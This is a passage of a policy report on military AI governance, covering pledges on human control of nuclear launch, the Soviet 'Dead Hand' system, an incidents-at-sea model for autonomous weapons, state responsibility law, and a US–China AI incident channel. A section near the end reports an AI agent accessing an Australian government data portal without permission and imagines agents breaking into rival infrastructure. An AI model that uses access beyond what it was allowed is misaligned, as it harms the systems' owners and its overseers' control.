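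Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting the same day, which gave them an opportunity to bring Russia into the pledge. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) does not mention AI. In it the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue could cover AI in nuclear command, but the leaders did not commit to that.

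An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that public statements by France's president and ministers had bound the country to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But the court looked for a clear intention to be bound, and warned against reading such statements broadly when they limit a state's freedom. A treasury secretary's paraphrase of a private conversation would be a poor basis for a legal claim against the United States, and even weaker against China.

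### Warning, assessment, decision and launch

A nuclear response usually begins when satellites detect the heat of rising missiles and radars track them. Officers then assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. A head of state decides what to do. If the decision is to fire, staff transmit a coded order, and crews check that it is genuine before they launch.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) observes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how those systems process, verify and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI integration is under way without adequate safeguards. It wants every nuclear-armed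 state to review its systems for ways AI could cause them to fail.

A promise about the decision alone does not limit any of this:

| Text | Warning and assessment | Decision | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK–French statement, 2022 | Human involvement in every critical step | Human control | Human involvement in every critical step |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
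| US defence act for 2025 | No human role specified | The president's | "Positive human actions" |
| India, 2026 | Not mentioned | "Taken by humans" | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen, as Bessent described it | Unclear: an assessment may not count as a "decision" | A human "involved" | A human "involved" before a major operation |
| Shenzhen, in Xinhua's account | Only a general call for human control of AI | The same | The same |

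The omission matters because people have caught dangerous errors before a leader had to make a decision. The political scientist Nathan Orlando recounts one case in the journal *Survival*, as reported in Russian by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*. On 5 October 1960 a radar station in Greenland warned the North American air defence command of a Soviet missile attack, with a stated probability of 99.9%. The new radar's signals had bounced off the moon as it rose over Norway. The station corrected the error before the command had informed the president. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged a warning from the Soviet system false before it reached the leadership.

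Software could have made the same correction, perhaps faster, if its designers had thought of the moon. Automated assessment is not necessarily worse than human assessment, but it risks hiding a disagreement between sensors that would have made a person doubt the warning.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a leader receives a serious false warning once every 20 years. A leader who can see that the satellites and radars disagree rejects the warning 95% of the time. If software merges both sources into a single high-confidence estimate, the leader rejects it only half the time. Mistaken decisions to retaliate would then occur once in 40 years instead of once in 400. Both cases would comply with the Biden–Xi pledge, because a human makes the decision each time.

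Time also limits human control. A Cold War intercontinental missile took less than 30 minutes to arrive. Orlando argues that neighbours such as India and Pakistan have less time, and that hypersonic missiles and radar evasion could cut this to three minutes. A leader with three minutes can approve or reject an assessment but can hardly investigate it. Taking weapons off high alert, as India has long proposed, might therefore do more for human judgement than another promise to keep humans in charge. A commitment not to use nuclear weapons first might also do more, and India says it is ready to put one into a multilateral legal agreement.

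### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", is the best-known case of automation in the later stages of the chain. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the top leaders, could automatically pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator.

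After the Cold War, former Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, said that leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

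If that is right, Perimeter would pass some versions of the pledge and fail others. A person made the final choice, so a government could claim that it kept "human control over the decision" and that a person was "involved". The 2022 statement, which Russia did not sign, is stricter because it requires human involvement in every critical action that informs the decision. Perimeter itself established that an attack had happened and that the leaders were out of reach, and these findings were central to the crew's decision. The command rockets also sent the order to the missiles without the usual people in between.

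The crew may have been a weak safeguard. After a real attack, they would have been cut off from everyone who could correct a false reading, and they would already have had orders for the situation the system reported. But they could have refused to follow them, which a computer would not have done.

Perimeter may also have made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leadership died. Without it, the leader would have had more reason to launch before the missiles landed. Automating retaliation can therefore give leaders more time to decide whether to strike first or on warning.

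It is uncertain how much of this applies today. In 2011 the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Outsiders do not know how Russia has modernised it, whether it now uses AI, which sensors it relies on, or whether the crew still has a real choice. The older descriptions come mostly from a few former insiders, whose accounts outsiders cannot check. The public evidence therefore does not establish whether Russia has handed nuclear launch to a machine or whether a person could stop it.

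### Why rivals can accept the pledge

Each government fears an error in the other's system at least as much as one in its own. An accidental Chinese launch would be a disaster for the United States however well American systems worked. Both governments also give up little by making the pledge. They do not have to reduce their warheads or admit inspectors, and leaders generally want to keep the decisions it covers for themselves. Bessent separated the understanding from the contest over AI, saying that the need for a human in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

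States give up little by making the pledge, which suggests that it may change little. Suppose that automating nuclear launch would benefit a state by making its threats more credible, but that its system might fire by mistake. If the expected harm from a mistaken launch is larger than the benefit, the state will keep people in charge with or without a promise. If the benefit is larger, a promise that nobody can check gives the state little reason to hold back.

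But if one side automates, the other might follow. If a state's restraint would keep its rival from automating, the state does better to hold back whenever *a* + *r* is larger than *g*, where *r* is the expected harm from errors in the rival's automated system. With *a* at 2, *g* at 3 and *r* at 4, a state that considered only its own system would automate, but one that expected its rival to copy it would not. Even without inspection, a pledge can help by giving each side a reason to expect restraint from the other.

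The benefit *g* is real. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 sitting British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to consider a Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervened. Some read that people controlled the strike, while others read that an automated system would launch it if it detected NATO forces. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, a summary of their article, reports that the automated version made the public over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the members of parliament about 9% more likely to favour withdrawing from Estonia's defence.

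Most participants did not change their position. If the politicians were split evenly between the two versions, each group had only about fifty members, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The logic is still plausible, because an automated system works like a tripwire, leaving no leader who might back down. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have made a defensive version of this argument, saying that the United States needs its own automated "Dead Hand" system to deter an attack on Washington.

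A public pledge to keep humans in control somewhat discourages governments from using automation to coerce others, because an automated threat works only if the other side knows about it. A government that had made the pledge would have to break it openly to make the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz add that governments may bluff about having such a system, and a bluff would break the pledge just as visibly. The pledge does much less to stop a state from secretly building a system to reassure its own leaders, as the Soviet Union seems to have done.

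### "Major" and "involved"

Extending the pledge from nuclear weapons to conventional operations makes it more relevant to the incidents that could start a war, but harder to keep. Leaders have never wanted to delegate nuclear use in ordinary circumstances, but they do want fast conventional forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its opponents can. The United States is planning its Autonomous Warfare Command.

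Neither government has said which operations are major or how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If an armed vessel killed two sailors on a neighbour's patrol boat, the shooting would probably not count as a major operation, so most versions of Bessent's rule would not have prevented it. Yet the neighbour might treat it as the start of one. The size of an operation also depends partly on how a government counts. If 300 drones each select and attack one radar, the government could describe 300 minor engagements or one major campaign.

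A definition based on the target would be harder to evade. For instance, two governments could agree that a person must approve any attack, however small, on the other's territory, crewed ships, nuclear forces or warning satellites. This rule would cover the patrol boat and most attacks likely to frighten a nuclear power. It would also rule out some automatic fire that both militaries value, which may be why the leaders preferred the word "major".

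"Involved" sets an even lower standard than "in control". The admiral who approved a strike from his software's list was involved. An officer who switches on a swarm and cannot recall it is also involved, as is one who watches without the authority to intervene. Liao warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations, a problem known as automation bias.

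A government could not easily tell whether its rival was keeping the promise. Satellite images can show how many missiles a state has, but not whether an officer studied the evidence before approving an attack or approved it within seconds. After an attack, the state responsible would also have a strong motive to claim either that a person had authorised it or that a machine had acted alone, whichever would harm the state less.

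Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war, and that governments should develop them "before paying a terrible price". American and Chinese officers could begin with a case such as two patrol drones over disputed water, and each write down who would have to approve the first shot. If their answers differed, they would know that the two sides mean different things by "involved".

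## Rules and channels for incidents caused by autonomous machines

Even governments that keep every promise about human control need a way to deal with an attack that nobody ordered. On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India said nothing in public for two days, then blamed an accidental firing during routine maintenance. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and complained that India had not told it at once, although the two armies have a hotline. India investigated alone and later dismissed three air force officers.

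Neither country escalated, and the missile was an ordinary one that people had fired by mistake. An autonomous weapon would have made almost every stage of the episode harder to handle.

### From detection to compensation

To keep an incident like this from escalating, the injured state has to notice it, work out whose machine caused it and find out whether the owner intended it. The owner then has to stop the machine, explain what happened and repair or compensate for the damage.

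Pakistan's radar followed the missile from the Indian side of the border, so Pakistan knew within minutes what had happened and who owned the missile. The government that owned the armed vessel that killed two sailors learned of the shooting only from its neighbour's protest, so it had no explanation to offer when the protest arrived.

Ownership can be uncertain, or one side can pretend that it is. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an underwater drone near the Philippines. The American survey ship that had launched it was a few hundred metres away, and its crew was asking by radio for the drone's return. China later said its sailors had found an unidentified device and taken it to protect shipping. It returned the drone after five days. Ownership can be harder to establish when several armed forces buy the same model of drone, or when an AI agent runs on rented servers in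 an unrelated country.

Intent is the hardest thing to establish after an incident. If a crewed ship opens fire, its admiral can call the captain and ask why, but if an autonomous vessel does, the admiral has to recover its records, and engineers may need weeks to explain them. Until then, the admiral can truthfully say only that officers meant to send the vessel and chose its target settings but did not foresee this encounter, which an angry neighbouring country may take as an evasion.

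If a software fault caused the shooting, every vessel with the same software might do it again, so the safe response is to recall all of them. That would leave the owner without those vessels during a crisis, when it thinks it may need them. Some may also be out of radio contact because of jamming or because their mission requires silence.

An explanation helps only if the other side believes it. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its planners had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Many Chinese officials did not believe this explanation, although it was detailed and the United States paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and $28 million for the building. Data from an autonomous weapon would be no easier to believe, because the owner could have altered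 it. Sharing a complete record would also reveal what the weapon's sensors can and cannot detect.

Payment is the most familiar step. In the 1996 settlement over Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Governments can leave blame unresolved in this way, but usually only after tensions have eased.

### How the 1972 agreement worked

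During the 1960s American and Soviet ships followed each other closely and made dangerous maneuvers. In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped against the US destroyer *Walker* twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed, killing its crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

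The agreement regulated what captains and pilots did when they met. It did not limit how many ships either navy had or where on the high seas they could go. Ships had to stay well clear of each other to avoid collisions, including when one was spying on the other. Crews could not simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and could not shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots could not make mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft, and captains would use agreed signals to show what they were about to do.

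The procedures mattered as much as the rules. After a collision or a close call, each navy gave its account to the other side's naval attaché in its capital. Officers from both navies met every year, away from the press, to review the year's incidents using photographs and logs. An American captain who thought a Soviet destroyer had cut across his bow could expect naval officers to examine his complaint.

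American naval officials reported that dangerous incidents became much rarer, and in 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control. Some of the improvement may have come from the general thaw in relations in the early 1970s. But the annual meetings continued when relations worsened in the early 1980s, which suggests that both navies found them useful in their own right.

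The agreement did not restrain a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea. The American ships had entered waters that the Soviet Union regarded as its own, to assert a right of passage, and the agreement covered only the high seas. The same problem arises in disputed waters, where patrol drones are most likely to meet.

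Two features of the agreement would need to change for machines. First, it relies on seamanship. The negotiators considered fixed minimum distances but never agreed on any, so competent captains had to judge for themselves what "well clear" meant. Software needs a number or a method for calculating one, and two navies could choose different ones. Second, the agreement worked through people who could be embarrassed. A captain who received a reprimand behaved differently next time. The equivalent for an autonomous vessel is a change to its settings. This has an advantage, because a navy can make the same correction across the whole fleet in a day, whereas it has to train each new captain.

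### An agreement for autonomous incidents

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the 1972 agreement. States would agree in advance how their autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave around each other's forces, and would have a set way to raise and settle incidents. The proposal is an outline, so governments would still have to negotiate the rules.

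Like the 1972 ban on pointing weapons at passing ships, the rules might ban aiming targeting lasers or fire-control radar at the other side's aircraft in peacetime. In the earlier case of the two patrol drones, where a range-finding laser set off a false missile warning, such a ban could have prevented the warning even if nobody knew the laser could cause one. If the southern drones' sensors had reported a dozen false launches over the previous year without anyone firing, officers could also have compared records at an annual meeting and found the cause.

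Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that states mark their autonomous systems, visibly or with an electronic signal. A captain who knows that a vessel has nobody aboard will not mistake its radio silence for defiance. They proposed that states agree on areas closed to autonomous systems, which would prevent some encounters. They also suggested that states explain publicly how they test military AI, work towards common standards and share civilian research on AI safety. Their other recommendations were talks between armed forces and between academics, a code of conduct, and keeping people in charge of nuclear launches and aboard anything that carries nuclear weapons.

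Most of these steps are deliberately modest. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. A government can accept confidence-building measures before it knows which weapons it is willing to give up.

One objection to the proposals is that a predictable machine is easy to exploit. If a drone must keep its distance, an opponent can push it back by flying at it. Crewed ships have the same weakness in principle, but a captain who recognises the trick can stop cooperating, whereas software may not detect it. The two sides could reduce the problem by making the duty to turn depend on who approached whom, but both would then need to record the encounter in the same way.

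Marking autonomous vessels has drawbacks. An armed force will not want to reveal which of its vessels an opponent can sink without killing anyone. It might also mark a remotely piloted vessel as autonomous so that it could blame the software for a deliberate attack. Observers cannot tell autonomous vessels from remotely piloted ones, so any rule that applies only to autonomous systems invites disputes about whether a particular drone was autonomous. A rule that covers all uncrewed vehicles, or all vehicles, would avoid those disputes.

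Sharing test methods could help a rival build more reliable weapons. Horowitz and Scharre's approach assumes that each side benefits when the other's weapons have fewer accidents, which is true in peacetime but less clear in war. A government might reasonably share methods for preventing accidental fire and withhold any that improve accuracy, though some methods do both.

The most troubling objection is that an agreement for accidents gives governments a respectable excuse for deliberate attacks. A government that wanted to test its neighbour's reactions could send an autonomous vessel to shoot at a patrol boat, then report a malfunction, apologise and pay compensation. It could do the same with a crewed ship, but the captain might later reveal the order. The agreement could discourage this by requiring the owner to recall every system with the same software until it had found the fault.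 A government that had faked an accident would then lose the use of its fleet for weeks, and would find it hard to explain a second accident of the same kind.

### What the law requires after an unintended attack

When a navy's autonomous weapon fires, international law treats the state, rather than the machine, as having acted, just as it does when a gunner fires without permission. This follows from the general rules of state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a body of experts that works for the UN General Assembly, set out in 2001. Under these rules, whatever a state's armed forces do counts as the state's own conduct, even if they exceed their orders.

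The rules differ for private machines. A state is responsible for a company's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, trained, equipped and helped to organise the Contra rebels, but the International Court of Justice held that it would be responsible for their violations of humanitarian law only if it had effective control of the operations concerned. A government that merely licensed an AI company, or bought its products, would fall well short of effective control.

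A government may have duties to address dangers on its territory even if it did not create them. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for mines that damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters. The Court did not decide who had laid the mines, but found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. On similar reasoning, a government could be liable if it knows that an AI agent on its territory is breaking into a foreign system and does nothing.

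A state that breaks international law must stop the breach and make full reparation through restoration, compensation or an apology. The general rules do not require intention or negligence, though a particular obligation may. Some lawyers think, for example, that an accident cannot breach the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Even then, the injured state could usually rely on another rule, such as the immunity of its warships or its sovereignty over its territory, so a government that causes damage by accident will probably still owe compensation.

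The state could try to plead force majeure, meaning that an event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. But this defence fails if the state helped to cause the event or accepted the risk of it. If its navy switched on a weapon knowing that it could not foresee each target, the state would find it hard to argue that it had not accepted the risk.

The more dangerous question is whether a malfunction can be an armed attack and so justify self-defence. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice used "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident. On that test alone, a software malfunction that sank a destroyer with 300 people aboard would be an armed attack, whatever anybody intended. But the Court also said that it was difficult to classify some Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica because it knew so little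 about their circumstances or possible motives, which suggests that motive is also relevant.

In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice ruled on Iran's claim against the United States for destroying oil installations in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The United States said it had acted in self-defence after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a tanker under its flag, and a mine damaged one of its frigates. The Court held that the United States had not proved Iran was responsible for either incident. It also observed that nobody could have aimed the missile at that particular tanker from more than 100 kilometres away, and that whoever fired it had programmed it to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. The Court likewise found no proof that Iran had laid mines specifically to harm American ships.

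This is close to a description of an autonomous weapon, whose user does not choose the particular ship it hits. The Court did not go so far as to say that a state can claim self-defence only if it shows that somebody meant to strike it in particular. It mentioned intention alongside the weakness of the evidence, and declined to rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence. If the passage were read broadly, so that a state struck by an autonomous weapon had to prove such intention, users of less discriminating weapons would get more protection, which would be a strange result.

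Lawyers disagree about when an incident justifies force in self-defence. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, considers a spying operation that unexpectedly wrecked another country's critical infrastructure. A majority of its experts held that this could be an armed attack, because only scale and effects matter. Others were unwilling to call it one. Tom Ruys's 2010 book on Article 51 of the UN Charter treats hostile intent as relevant, especially in separating small armed attacks from errors. The United States has long rejected the requirement that an attack be grave, and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. In *Oil Platforms*, Judge Bruno Simma took the middle position that a state may answer a smaller attack with limited and proportionate defensive force.

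The two sides are closer in practice than in theory, because self-defence must also be necessary. The Tallinn majority accepted that this requirement would be hard to meet after an unintended attack. Almost any lawyer would agree that the patrol boat may sink an autonomous vessel that is still firing. But once the vessel has stopped and its owner has admitted the fault and recalled the rest of the fleet, an attack on the owner's ports would defend nobody. A quick and credible explanation can therefore remove the legal case for retaliation, as well as some of the anger behind it. However, the injured government decides for itself how to respond in the first hours, and the Court issued both judgments years after the events.

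### The channel between Washington and Beijing

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a line of communication for AI incidents. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had just held their first AI dialogue. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

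The public texts are short and nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". Each also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. The difference between "SI" (super intelligence) and "AI" probably has no legal meaning. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept to "AI". The difference could matter later if an official argued that a simple drone or a fraud bot was not "super intelligence" and so fell outside the arrangement.

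In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's summary of the speech, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

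As Bessent described it, the channel would mainly carry warnings from the country whose model had misbehaved. He did not say whether the other country could also use it to ask questions. The victim will often be the first to notice an intrusion, so a channel limited to those warnings would go unused when it was most useful.

Neither the United States nor China has defined an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knows what kind of notice each side would give. The phrase "its models" is also ambiguous. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said on 20 November that attackers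 were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, it is unclear whether China would be required, or able, to warn anyone.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that governments can define an incident by the danger it poses, without knowing its cause. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. A similar agreement for AI might cover any incident in which an autonomous system fired on the other side's forces or entered its military, power or financial networks.

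The new line might not cover an incident in which a drone opened fire. China's foreign ministry said in September that the Chinese and US militaries would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI agent that broke into a naval network could fall under either arrangement, and officials would lose time if each office thought the other was handling it.

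| | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | US–China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Collisions, damage and other incidents at sea | "Incidents", not defined |
| Who talks | The two navies, through attachés | Not announced |
| Rules of conduct | Keep clear, no mock attacks, notice of dangerous exercises | None |
| What follows an incident | Exchange of accounts, then discussion at a yearly meeting | Not announced |

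The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November does not seem to have filled these gaps. The Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Global Times that working teams now had to put the leaders' earlier understandings into practice (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

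The US government is also wary of going much further. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. That need not prevent a working hotline, which would not restrict what either country builds.

Earlier communication lines between the United States and China have a poor record in crises. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who could speak for the government. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The equipment worked in both cases, but Chinese leaders may have wanted time to agree on a position or used silence to show anger. A new line alone would not change either habit.

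### When an AI agent breaks into a government system

In June 2026 an OpenAI AI agent accessed an Australian government data portal without permission. OpenAI told the Australian government in September. The intrusion was one of several by the company's agents that became public that year. No one has said that a government ordered it, and Australia is a close American ally, so the episode remained a matter of computer security and of what OpenAI should have reported and when.

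Between rivals, the same event could look like espionage. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' explainer, imagines agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and finds it "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Chinese analysts who found an American company's agent in a government system might suspect espionage because intelligence agencies sometimes work through companies. An agent can also try many systems in a short time, and a burst of simultaneous intrusions would look like a planned campaign.

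The intrusion would probably fall far below the legal threshold for an armed attack, since it injured nobody and destroyed nothing. The United States would not automatically be legally responsible for the company's actions. But China would have to decide how to respond before anyone had established those facts, and it could retaliate, for instance by breaking into an American system.

Suppose China discovered the intrusion in June and asked about it over the new channel. American officials would check with their own agencies and truthfully deny any involvement, because the company had not yet told them. Three months later they would have to correct themselves, and China would have good reason to distrust their next denial. Fujimoto and Benz note that companies are driving the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. The officials who answer China's questions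 may therefore know less about the machine than the company's engineers do.

A denial is also weak evidence, because a guilty government would issue one too. If China began by thinking that there was a 40% chance the intrusion was deliberate, a bare denial should leave that figure at 40%. Imagine instead that the United States handed over the agent's activity records and had the company suspend the system. If it would do this after 90% of genuine accidents, but after only 20% of deliberate attacks because the records might expose the operation, China's estimate should fall to about 13%:

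(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13

The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows where a channel would help. Delivering a denial faster is of little use. It is more useful to set out in advance what evidence each side will provide and what it will switch off, because a refusal to do either would then be informative.

If China had not noticed the intrusion, American officials would instead have to decide in September whether to report it. Reporting it would embarrass the United States and might reveal a weakness in Chinese systems that American intelligence agencies would rather keep secret. If officials expected the discovery of an unreported intrusion to do five times as much harm as reporting it, reporting would be better only if they thought the chance of discovery was above 20%. A firm duty to report would increase the harm from discovery, because China would also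 learn that the United States had broken a promise.

Such a duty would be ineffective unless companies had to report incidents to their own governments quickly. A rule giving them 24 hours, for example, would let officials answer a first inquiry by saying that they did not yet know, had asked every major developer, and would report back the next day. That answer is less satisfying than a denial, but they would not have to withdraw it later.

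## Other forums, routes to adoption and checks on compliance

Governments can set rules for encounters between armed machines outside the CCW, through the UN General Assembly, a summit, a separate treaty or their own laws. Under most of these options no single state has a veto, but a state that dislikes the result can usually stay out of it.

### What the other forums have produced

The General Assembly includes every UN member, and about a third of them have never joined the CCW. The Assembly deals with international security as a whole, so a government can raise the risk of an unintended war there without presenting it as a question of humanitarian law. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the next month by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026 the committee approved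 another resolution by 163 to 5. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023 but opposed the 2025 and 2026 resolutions.

These majorities do not bind anyone. The Assembly can commission reports, call a treaty conference or arrange meetings, such as the two days of consultations that states held in New York in May 2025, but it cannot give orders to the CCW. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

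The Netherlands and South Korea have led a separate series of Assembly resolutions on military AI in general, including software that advises commanders. The first passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2. A second followed a year later and called for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026.

The same two countries started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. About sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

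More specific texts may have put some governments off, though the American change also followed a change of president. The summits are useful for comparing how armed forces test and supervise AI, but they provide no way to check what a government does after endorsing a document.

The United States also launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The endorsing states promised, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would help prevent accidents. But most of these states are friends of the United States, and the most dangerous encounters would be between rivals.

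Unofficial dialogues can include those rivals. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese academics, former officials and retired officers to discuss AI and security. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms, which matters when two governments may mean different things by "involved". Participants can work through a hypothetical clash between drones without committing their governments to anything, and can suggest ideas that officials could not. However, they may know little about their own side's current weapons, and their governments can ignore them.

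### Who can block each route

| Route | Who can block it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Any CCW member | States that consent to the protocol |
| Treaty negotiated separately | Nobody, if the organisers allow votes | States that ratify it |
| Treaty put to a General Assembly vote | More than a third of the states voting | States that ratify it |
| Political declaration | Nobody, though any state can decline to endorse it | Endorsing governments, but not legally |
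| National directive | The government concerned | Its own armed forces |
| Domestic law | The legislature, or in some countries the president | That country's government, and companies if the law covers them |
| Supplier's conditions | A customer that buys elsewhere | Customers who accept the contract |

Any member can block a CCW protocol when the conference is deciding whether to adopt it, but once it is adopted, each state decides separately whether to join. The protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to be bound, and it binds only the states that have consented. Russia or the United States could therefore let a protocol pass and stay out of it. They might still object, because a text that everyone had adopted would make their conduct look worse, and courts might later cite it as evidence of what international law requires of all states.

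The protocol on blinding lasers shows that this route can work. CCW members adopted it in October 1995, it entered into force in July 1998, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council eventually joined. It bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure range, guide bombs or dazzle sensors. Autonomy is much harder to separate from the functions that armed forces want to keep.

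States can instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, under rules that allow voting. After the CCW's member states agreed in 1996 only to tighten restrictions on landmines, Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. During the negotiations the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign. Under the CCW's rules, the American objection would probably have weakened the treaty or blocked it. Within little more than a year of Canada's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force in 1999 after forty ratifications.

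Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban that needed thirty ratifications to take effect. Three years later the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have restricted these weapons without banning them. Many states that had supported the ban objected, and the protocol failed. A treaty outside the CCW can make a compromise with the major powers harder to reach, because its members will not want to endorse a lower standard.

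The third treaty route is to negotiate by consensus and move to a vote if a state blocks agreement. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014, after fifty ratifications.

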